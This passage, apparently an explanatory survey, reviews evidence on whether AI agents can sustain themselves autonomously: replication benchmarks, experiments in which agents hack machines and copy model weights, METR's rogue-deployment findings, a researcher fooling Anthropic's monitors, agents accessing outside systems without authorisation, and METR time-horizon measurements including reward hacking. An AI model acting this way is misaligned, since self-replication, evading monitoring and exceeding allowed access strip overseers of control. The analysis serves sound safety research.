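# How Far AI Agents Are from Self-Sustaining Autonomy: The Dispute over Missing Skills

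## What self-sustaining autonomy means and what agents are said to lack

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that shows it a situation as text, carries out the action it picks, and shows it the result. Companies use agents to write software and do many other tasks, and people start them, pay for them and step in when they break. Self-sustaining autonomy is the ability of agents to keep operating, obtain resources and replace lost copies indefinitely without human help. Researchers disagree about how many of the necessary skills agents still lack, and about whether more work of the present kind will supply them.

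### One step of the loop

Suppose an agent runs a small website that turns photographs of recipes into shopping lists for a few dollars a month, and it receives an alert that the site is down. The software around the model, known as its scaffold, puts together a text that contains the goal ("keep the site up and its bills paid"), a list of tools such as a command line, a browser and an email account, and a record of what the agent has done so far. The model reads this text, called its context, and produces more text, usually some reasoning and then an action. In this case the action is a command that prints the end of the server's log. The scaffold recognises the command, runs it on the server and gets back an error message saying that the disk is full. It adds the command and the message to the end of the context. The model then reads the whole of the longer context, and the sensible action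 now is to look for old files to delete.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built their agents this way in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent.

Every step an agent takes adds text to its context, and a model can only take in so much. OpenAI defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can use in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can use up the window. The simplest agent that Kinniment and colleagues tested had room for about 32,000 tokens, and its scaffold handled overflow crudely, by saving long outputs to a file and dropping the earliest actions once space ran out. On the recipe site, the dropped actions might have included the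 note of where the backups are. Anthropic's *Context Engineering for AI Agents* also describes a problem that starts before the window is full, "context rot", in which a model recalls things from its context less accurately as the amount of text increases.

None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what text the model produces. After a year on the recipe site, the model itself would be the same as on the first day. Anything it had learned would be in the context or in files the scaffold keeps.

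Developers do change the weights by training, and reinforcement learning is an especially important method for agents. The model tries tasks, and the training process adjusts its weights towards behaviour that scores well, so somebody or something has to produce the score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The recipe agent would face both sorts of work. A program can check within seconds whether the site is back up, but it may take months to find out whether raising the subscription price was wise, and even then the answer could be unclear.

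### From replication to staying in business

Discussion of self-sustaining agents owes much of its vocabulary to the 2023 evaluation. Kinniment and colleagues carried it out at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. They introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for a system that can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
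- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

They deliberately left out the ability to steal the weights from a developer because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful for judging risk if the weights had already leaked. They worried that once agents can multiply outside human control, an evaluator has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do over years of running time, which is very hard to bound.

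Kinniment and colleagues gave twelve tasks, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet and installing an open model on a rented server, to four agents that ran on GPT-4 or Claude. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The group concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), but that the tests could not rule it out for agents of the near future. The group designed the tasks to be easier than ARA, so a system capable of ARA should have completed most or all of them. Failing the tasks was therefore stronger evidence against ARA than passing them would have been for it.

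Self-sustaining autonomy includes most of that list and also requires agents to keep running over time. Any single copy of an agent stops sooner or later, because a host closes the account, a payment fails, or a disk breaks. A population of agents lasts only if it sets up working replacements at least as fast as it loses copies.

"No human help" still allows trading with people, and the ARA definition already includes freelance income. One of the 2023 tasks was to count the dogs in a picture, and the evaluators would have accepted an agent that got people to count them. If a person restarts the crashed program or tops up its account, however, that counts as help.

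Several lesser achievements, such as finishing a long task, resemble self-sustaining autonomy. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them, and METR warns that the resulting figure measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone. An agent that completes an eight-hour task may have worked for an hour or two, with clear instructions and a computer that somebody else paid for.

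Copying itself once does not make an AI system self-sustaining. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) examines nine AI systems that had copied themselves. A copy shows little about whether a system can keep itself running until that copy can pay for the machine it runs on and survive the loss of that machine. Even the evidence on replication is thin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated it "speculative" because the two studies they assessed, on systems from mid-2025 or earlier, had conflicting results.

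An agent can also run for months with help from people in the background, and that help is easy to overlook. METR estimates that the thousand or so runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but its staff often have to restart them because the infrastructure has broken or a task needs fixing. A self-sustaining agent would have to notice and fix such problems itself, including those in its own scaffold.

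### Four disputed skills

Most of the argument is about four skills, and the recipe site needs all of them.

Long-horizon coherence means sticking to a goal and keeping a consistent picture of the situation over a long stretch of work. If the agent moves the site to a cheaper host in March, then in May it should still account for the move and should not be paying both hosts.

The agent needs error recovery when the monthly payment fails. Retrying the same card once is reasonable, but by the tenth attempt the agent should have read the error, worked out that the card has expired and found another way to pay before the host switches the server off.

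Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a new training run by the developer. If customers keep emailing about the same fault, such as the site reading "tbsp" as "tsp", a person who had answered those emails for six months would recognize the complaint from its first line and have a routine for handling it. An agent with fixed weights can match this only if it wrote good notes, finds them again, and can work from them as well as a person works from practice. Much of the dispute is about how far notes can replace learning.

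The last skill is the judgment to handle unfamiliar obstacles. For example, the payment company might freeze the site's account and ask for proof of the owner's identity when there is no owner. The agent would have several options, some illegal and most slow, and it could not test within the hour which one was right.

Real failures usually involve more than one missing skill. For example, an agent that forgets which host it uses will also misdiagnose an outage. This overlap can make test results hard to interpret, because one failed run may reflect a lapse of memory, a poor diagnosis or both.

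### When a gap is deep

People who agree that agents lack one of these skills can still disagree about what it would take to fix that. The lack may be an engineering gap, which more training, better scaffolds or larger models of the present kind would close. It may instead be a deep limitation, which would remain after developers had pushed hard on all of these, until someone found a new method of building or training models. In their 2023 evaluation, Kinniment and colleagues expected that later agents might do better through improved scaffolds, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or larger models.

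Stated like that, the disagreement can go on forever, since one side can always ask for another year. Researchers can test it by checking whether the shortfall shrinks steadily as newer models come out, and whether it shrinks on tasks unlike those the models trained on.

For the first, an evaluator needs to run the same tasks on a series of models, because results from a single generation are weak evidence. For example, more than half of one 2023 agent's unfinished tasks ended in repetitive loops. Kinniment and colleagues thought that small changes to the scaffold or fine-tuning might reduce the looping, and that it seemed unlikely to improve predictably as models grew. At the time, neither reading could be ruled out.

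The second observation matters because a developer can often remove a particular failure, such as the one with expired cards, by training on it. That helps less when an agent is on its own, because it will eventually meet a problem that nobody built a training task for. If a shortfall shrinks only on familiar kinds of task, a company with engineers on hand may reasonably call it an engineering gap, but for self-sustaining autonomy it is much closer to a deep limitation.

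There was a hint of wider transfer even in 2023. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version of GPT-4 to be more helpful and less harmful, apparently not to make it better at replication, but it completed a few more of the twelve tasks than an earlier version had. The comparison is imperfect because the agent with the earlier version also had a much smaller context window.

Both observations assume that the tests show what a model can do, but the tests may not. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* attributes earlier failures at replication to evaluations that did not bring out the models' full abilities. If so, part of the apparent gap came from the tests rather than the models. The paper concedes that it could not confirm this, because the earlier evaluators had not disclosed enough about their scaffolds and task settings. The second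 observation is similarly hard for outsiders to check, since they seldom know exactly what a company trained its model on.

### Three camps

The evaluators measure what agents can do and tend to leave open why they fail. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, the most prominent evaluator, finds that agents can complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, but are significantly weaker at strategic judgment. It concludes that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one robust against a determined effort to shut it down. Such agents would run on the company's computers, so they would not have to pay for their own. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.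 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Forecasters with short timelines expect the remaining gaps to close soon, with AI doing much of the work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that AI systems that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This forecast is about automated research, so applying it to self-sustaining agents requires inference. But they also forecast AI that can automate all white-collar work, and such a system could presumably keep a recipe site in business. On this view, the missing skills are engineering gaps, or at least gaps that automated researchers would soon find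 a way around.

The sceptics doubt that test scores are a good guide to work outside the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents handling far shorter pieces of real work than the popular forecasts imply, and that the discrepancy is growing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America on METR's latest results, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Neither position requires a fundamental limitation. Naam's complaint would stand even if engineering could close every gap, so long as the gaps closed more slowly than the charts suggest. Some sceptics go further and hold that present methods cannot produce continual learning or sound judgment at all, a much stronger claim that needs its own evidence.

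## Which parts of self-sustaining operation agents already manage

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a benchmark that later work on this question uses as its starting point. *RepliBench* splits autonomous replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running for long periods. It tests five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families.

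The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when the tasks were at their hardest. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model with a 7% chance of success on each try would pass about half the time. That may be good enough when an agent can start over without consequences, but much less so for a task like paying a hosting bill, where a few failed attempts could get the server switched off.

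The models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and get model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that many businesses run on new customers and to set up agents that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in their weak areas or if people helped them.

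RepliBench scored each task separately, so no agent had to use the result of one task in the next. A model could do well on most of the tasks and still fail to complete them in sequence. Three groups tested longer sequences in 2026.

### Whole sequences in prepared networks

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, told agents to break into a test computer and set up a working copy of a language model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0%, and GPT-5.4, released seven months later, in 33%. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did more than half the time.

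The Claude and GPT agents installed a copy of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The Qwen models, however, copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from one machine to three more in a row, on three continents, with each new copy starting the next attempt. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention.

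One successful chain doesn't show how often chains succeed. Air and colleagues measured the later links with a larger Qwen model, starting each link from a copy that an earlier run had set up. The model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first link, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, but the targets also differed between links.

Several things made this easier than it would be in the real world. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the defences that companies normally run. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack, and they had provided machines powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether the agent could do it. The copies also had no bills to pay and did not need to keep running after the experiment.

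A group led by the University of Toronto ran its agent for longer. According to CleverHans, the group's own site, the agent does its reasoning on computing power taken from the machines it spreads to. The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks* reports that the group ran 15 experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, and that the agent operated for seven days without human help. That is far from indefinite operation, but much closer to it than anything Palisade tried. The conditions again favored the agent, since every machine had at least one known flaw and the network had no firewall, antivirus or intrusion detection software. The researchers deliberately gave the agent no means of hiding, so the experiments can't show how long it would last once an administrator noticed it.

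Anthropic investigated how small a model can be and still replicate itself. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models completed a simplified version of the whole process. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

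Zhou and Freeman also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*), or about 34,000 a day, roughly enough to fill the context window of the simplest agent that METR tested in 2023. The model that could complete the chain was a different one from the model that fitted on these cheap devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small self-copying models may be possible soon after.

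Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, criticized the experiment in remarks that Nolan quotes. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He considered the experiment "engineered to succeed" and thought it still fell short of its headline. Zhou and Freeman accept part of this criticism. Saxton quotes them as saying that they do not yet have "a full rogue replicator", and reports that they treat the results as an upper bound because the machines required no login.

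Kurtzer's objection seems right as a warning against predicting how far such an agent would spread through real homes. It is a weaker objection to the finding about combining steps, because the small models still couldn't combine them even though the open machines made the task easier.

Other experts doubt that a capable model could move around unnoticed. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, several of them say that sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that each copy took only 30 to 60 minutes, while a typical company needs ten days to detect an intruder, and that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. Both points have some force, and whether a transfer would be noticed probably depends on the network. As of October 2026, an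 agent small enough to avoid the problem would have been one of those that made mistakes in joining the steps.

### When someone tries to stop the agent

None of these tests included a defender. The best evidence on how agents fare against one comes from the Frontier Risk Report that METR published in May 2026, after studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not defend it, and could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. The agents' weak areas included strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

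To test the defences, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A company can read a model's rough equivalent of those notes, the written reasoning that models relied on for hard tasks. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to disable the monitors.

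These findings describe models from early 2026, and METR expected them to become outdated quickly. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that agents under test reached outside systems in several incidents that year, including one in July in which OpenAI agents accessed the systems of the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation.

### What the conflicting studies measured

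Uuk and colleagues based their "speculative" rating for autonomous replication on two studies. The 2025 paper on AI systems that had copied themselves counted in favour, and RepliBench counted against. The reviewers gave both studies the same marks for quality, judging that they measured the right thing reasonably well but warranted caution about how much of the ability they covered and how well their results would apply in the real world.

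The studies disagree partly because RepliBench tested agents on many separate tasks, while the 2025 paper tested them on fewer scenarios that combined several steps. A system can copy itself onto a machine it already has access to and still fail an identity check. Uuk and colleagues found that neither study showed an agent replicating over a sustained period while dealing with a realistic series of challenges, such as obtaining resources and avoiding detection.

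The reviewers stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so none of the 2026 experiments affected the rating. Their rules rate a property "weakly plausible" when the evidence is mostly positive but flawed. Adding the Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic results would probably move replication into that category. A much stronger rating would be hard to reach, since Uuk and colleagues suggest that highly realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible under responsible research practices. For example, a researcher can't responsibly release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see how long it lasts.

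### Why people count the missing skills differently

A count of the skills agents still lack wouldn't mean much, because it depends on how the skills are grouped and how hard the tasks are. RepliBench's results for the best model it tested support at least three fair counts. Its summary points to two weaknesses, identity checks and lasting deployments. By task family, the model fell short on 5 of 20, or on 11 of 20 in their hardest versions.

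The small models in Anthropic's tests raise a similar problem. They could do many of the steps but made mistakes in putting them together. They may lack a skill, perhaps planning or keeping track of progress. Or each step may work most of the time and the small failures add up, in which case the models need to get better at what they already do.

Money and human help complicate the count further, because either can replace a skill. An agent that could not pass an identity check might still get an account if a person opened it for the agent. If that person volunteered, this would count as human help, but if the agent paid them out of its own income, the skill it needed would be earning enough money.

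An agent can steal computing power instead of earning money to pay for it. In the Toronto experiments, the agent ran on computers it had taken over, so it needed no income or bank account. But the owners of stolen computers want them back, so such an agent has to be good at hiding and at recovering after being removed. METR's results suggest agents are weak at this. By contrast, the agent that runs the recipe site has little reason to hide from its hosting company, but it has to pay the company every month.

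Repeated attempts can also make up for unreliability. Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research, discusses a self-spreading agent that completed a full attack about 37% of the time but kept operating despite the failures. Notes can help too. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This required no change to the weights, but setting up a model is a narrow task, and notes may help less with other tasks.

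The tests contain substitutions of this kind when a researcher picks the target, provides the hardware and starts the program for the agent. Some of the missing skills may therefore be untested. Whether the wish to replicate belongs on the list is also debatable. Air and colleagues treat it as separate from ability, and cite the UK AI Security Institute as having seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

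### One cause or several

Even with an agreed list of gaps, we would not know when agents could sustain themselves, because that also depends on how the gaps are related. Suppose there are five, and each has a 50% chance of closing by the end of next year. If all five come from one underlying weakness, they will close together, so there is a 50% chance that all are closed by then. If they are independent, the chance is about 3%. Two people could therefore agree about every individual skill and still disagree by years about the date, because with independent gaps the date depends on which one closes last.

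Some evidence suggests a shared cause. Air and colleagues did not train any model for replication, yet success rose steeply from one release to the next. They also recorded how far each run got, which shows where the Claude models failed. The table excludes runs in which the model refused.

| Stage reached | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
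|---|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Gained full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Moved the weights there | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Opus 4 usually failed at moving the weights. Opus 4.5 mostly managed that step but then failed at the end, when the copy had to answer. Opus 4.6 completed both steps. That two stages improved so much within nine months suggests they have something in common. Air and colleagues write that late failures in their experiments typically came from the context window overflowing or transfers timing out. Either problem could affect several stages at once, and engineers could fix both.

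But the table also shows that failure at one stage can keep the overall success rate low. Opus 4.5 was far better than Opus 4 at moving the weights and starting the model, but the overall success rate rose only from 6% for Opus 4 to 16% for Opus 4.5, because most runs still failed at the last stage. GPT-5 broke into the target in most runs but never produced a working copy.

The stages in Palisade's test are also all technical computer tasks that take minutes or hours, and the agent can quickly check whether each one worked. We should expect the same improvements in a model to help with all of them. We have less reason to expect this for the gaps that RepliBench and METR found. An identity check depends partly on documents and laws, which don't change when a better model comes out. Hiding from an investigator means dealing with someone who adapts. The gap METR found between engineering and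 strategy and stealth suggests that these abilities can improve at different rates, at least for a while.

A forecast that self-sustaining agents will arrive soon therefore depends on the other gaps closing about as fast as copying has improved, or on agents getting around them, for example by stealing computing power instead of renting it. The 2026 replication experiments don't show whether either will happen, because their agents faced no identity checks or defenders.

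## Growth in the length of tasks agents can complete

Palisade's copying test involved minutes or hours of work, but an agent that supports itself will also face jobs that take a person days. The longest record of how agents perform on such jobs comes from METR, which introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs. The horizon of the best models has doubled every few months, and forecasters with short timelines have used that trend in their forecasts.

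### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR measures a task's length by timing people who complete it. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The suite METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, and a typical task had about four human attempts, according to a re-analysis by two Berkeley statisticians, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long rather than the ordinary average of two and a half.

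METR then runs the agent six times on each task. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Staff look for reward hacking, in which an agent earns the score without doing the work, and rescore runs where they find it.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

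$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to complete a task, $p$ is the agent's chance of success, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are two numbers that METR fits separately for each agent. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success. The base-2 logarithm rises by 1 each time the task length doubles, so the left side falls by $\beta$. At even odds the left side is zero, which puts the 50% horizon at $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent has an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1.

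For example, METR gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's report on the model for an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes $\log_2(137/25) \approx 2.45$ doublings, over which the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1. So $\beta = \ln 4 / 2.45 \approx 0.565$, and each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.565}$, or about 0.57.

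An eight-hour task is 480 minutes long, which is 1.81 doublings beyond the 50% horizon. The formula gives

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = -0.565 \times 1.81 \approx -1.02$$

which means odds of about 0.36 and a success rate of about 26%. On a 40-hour task the same curve predicts about 9%. GPT-5's chances therefore shrank gradually as tasks got longer, with no sudden cutoff at its horizon.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can be an average of tasks an agent always completes and tasks it always fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. If the runs were independent and the fitted curves correct, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures,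 but 83% were. This limits how much repeated attempts can make up for unreliability. For example, retrying won't help the agent on the recipe site if identity checks are among the tasks it always fails.

The 80% figure is also less reliable than the 50% one. In a list of limitations that METR published in January 2026, one of the method's main authors explains that a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately. An agent that improves only on very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. The same author says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost none of them faulty.

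### The record so far

The March 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than threefold growth a year. Growth was already showing signs of speeding up. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

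METR revised its task suite in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on this version, Time Horizon 1.1, and the new figures generally fell within the old margins of error, but the trend looked faster. Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later fit for models since 2023 as a doubling every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

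By May the best models were nearly too capable for the suite to measure. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues therefore used a new suite, with more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than those in the original. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main results: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. That rate is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

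| Model | METR published its figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours, after a correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

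METR changed the tasks twice during this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but they fit the reported pace. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the horizon doubled about 4.1 times between the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra figures, which METR published about 15 months apart. That is one doubling every four months or slightly less.

### Does a longer horizon mean better coherence?

This record is evidence that agents are getting better at staying coherent only if METR's long tasks require coherence, which they mostly seem to. METR wants each task to be a single piece of work that nobody could easily split up, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they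 have already tried, so an agent that lost track of its earlier attempts would probably fail.

The argument also assumes that the time a task takes a human is a reasonable guide to how hard it is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts success well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but poorly in some other fields. METR found only a weak relationship when it tried the method on questions about videos. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming tasks, did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. The METR author regards price as a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours and still doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

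The weakest part of the argument is the claim that agents finish longer tasks *because* they keep track of them better. Long tasks also tend to need more expertise, so an agent could finish longer ones by knowing more. It could also make fewer mistakes at each step, which would let it finish longer tasks even if its chance of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of a task. Or it could need fewer steps. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing a program in one attempt where a person would revise it repeatedly.

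METR's distinction between difficulty and running time matters here. A shortcut through a programming task is a real gain because the program still gets written, but an agent can't shorten a month of running a website. The hosting bill arrives monthly and customers write when they like, so however quickly the agent works, it has to remember in May what it did in March.

The last step is to infer that no barrier will stop this progress. In its original paper, METR compared several shapes of growth and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date. METR has seen no sign of the growth slowing. One would expect an engineering gap to shrink steadily like this over many generations of models.

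It is less clear whether the shortfall also shrinks on tasks unlike those in training. The METR author points out that developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on anything a program can grade, so an evaluator who wants automatic grading is competing with the companies to build realistic tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which is some evidence of wider progress, but the horizons themselves varied enormously. Those for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent that could repair the recipe site's server might still struggle with the hosting company's sign-up page. According to Newsroom America, models also fell short of people on the judgment tasks in METR's November report.

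So the record is strong evidence against a fixed limit on agents' ability to do self-contained computer work that takes people hours or days. It supports a narrower claim about coherence, which is that whatever used to ruin long tasks now does so less often.

### Few long tasks and uncertain timings

Even that narrower claim depends on how well METR can measure long tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that it needed much longer ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes the resulting problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The suite then had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Once an agent does that well, hardly any tasks are near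 the length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

METR calculates its error bars by repeatedly redrawing the set of tasks at random and refitting the curve. This gave a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5, and 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. A METR author says he has no idea whether the "true" figure for Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thinks it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

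A poor curve fit can also distort a single model's result. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of how people use the chart, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. Its horizon was only 59 minutes because its failure on every task between two and four hours pulled the whole curve down. The critique objects to drawing conclusions about AI timelines and individual models from just 14 samples. METR (2026) reported in March 2026 that correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

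*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles. It describes the logistic curve as "a convenient functional form" and not an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down. It treats horizons as summaries that hold only for a particular set of tasks and choice of human times. That seems right, and METR says much the same about fields outside software.

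False successes can also inflate the measured time horizon. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on Time Horizon 1.1 tasks longer than eight hours. METR's checks are meant to catch these, but any they miss will have the largest effect at task lengths where the suite has the fewest tasks.

Cotra does not think any of this means that agents are worse than the chart suggests. She points to projects outside METR's suite in which agents wrote a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take people weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than most people expected or a naive reading of the horizons would imply. She notes that the tasks were very well specified, which probably explains much of the success.

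The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable human timing for 29% of the tasks, including most of the longer ones, and relied on an expert's estimate instead. METR's contractors lack the background of someone who does similar work every day, so their times are probably too long for an experienced employee. But leaving out failed attempts makes the times too short, since a person who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six to finish. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

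ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated how much these choices matter. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the margins of error by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

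If every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon is too, but the horizon still doubles in the same number of months. METR relies on this in defending its trend. Its tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so a twofold or threefold error in one part of the range barely changes the slope of the trend line. For the same reason, the METR author says, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

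This defence is stronger for the long-run trend than for the recent acceleration, which rests on a few years of data and on the tasks with the least reliable timings. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the METR author, has pointed out that a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

If METR's figure for GPT-5 is right but the tasks it counts as a working week really take 20 hours, the horizon would have doubled about 3.1 times between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, instead of 4.1. That is roughly one doubling every five months, which is still faster than the original seven-month pace.

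The chart could also understate the growth rate if METR's strongest contractors worked on the hardest tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test whether they did, and has asked METR for the data.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

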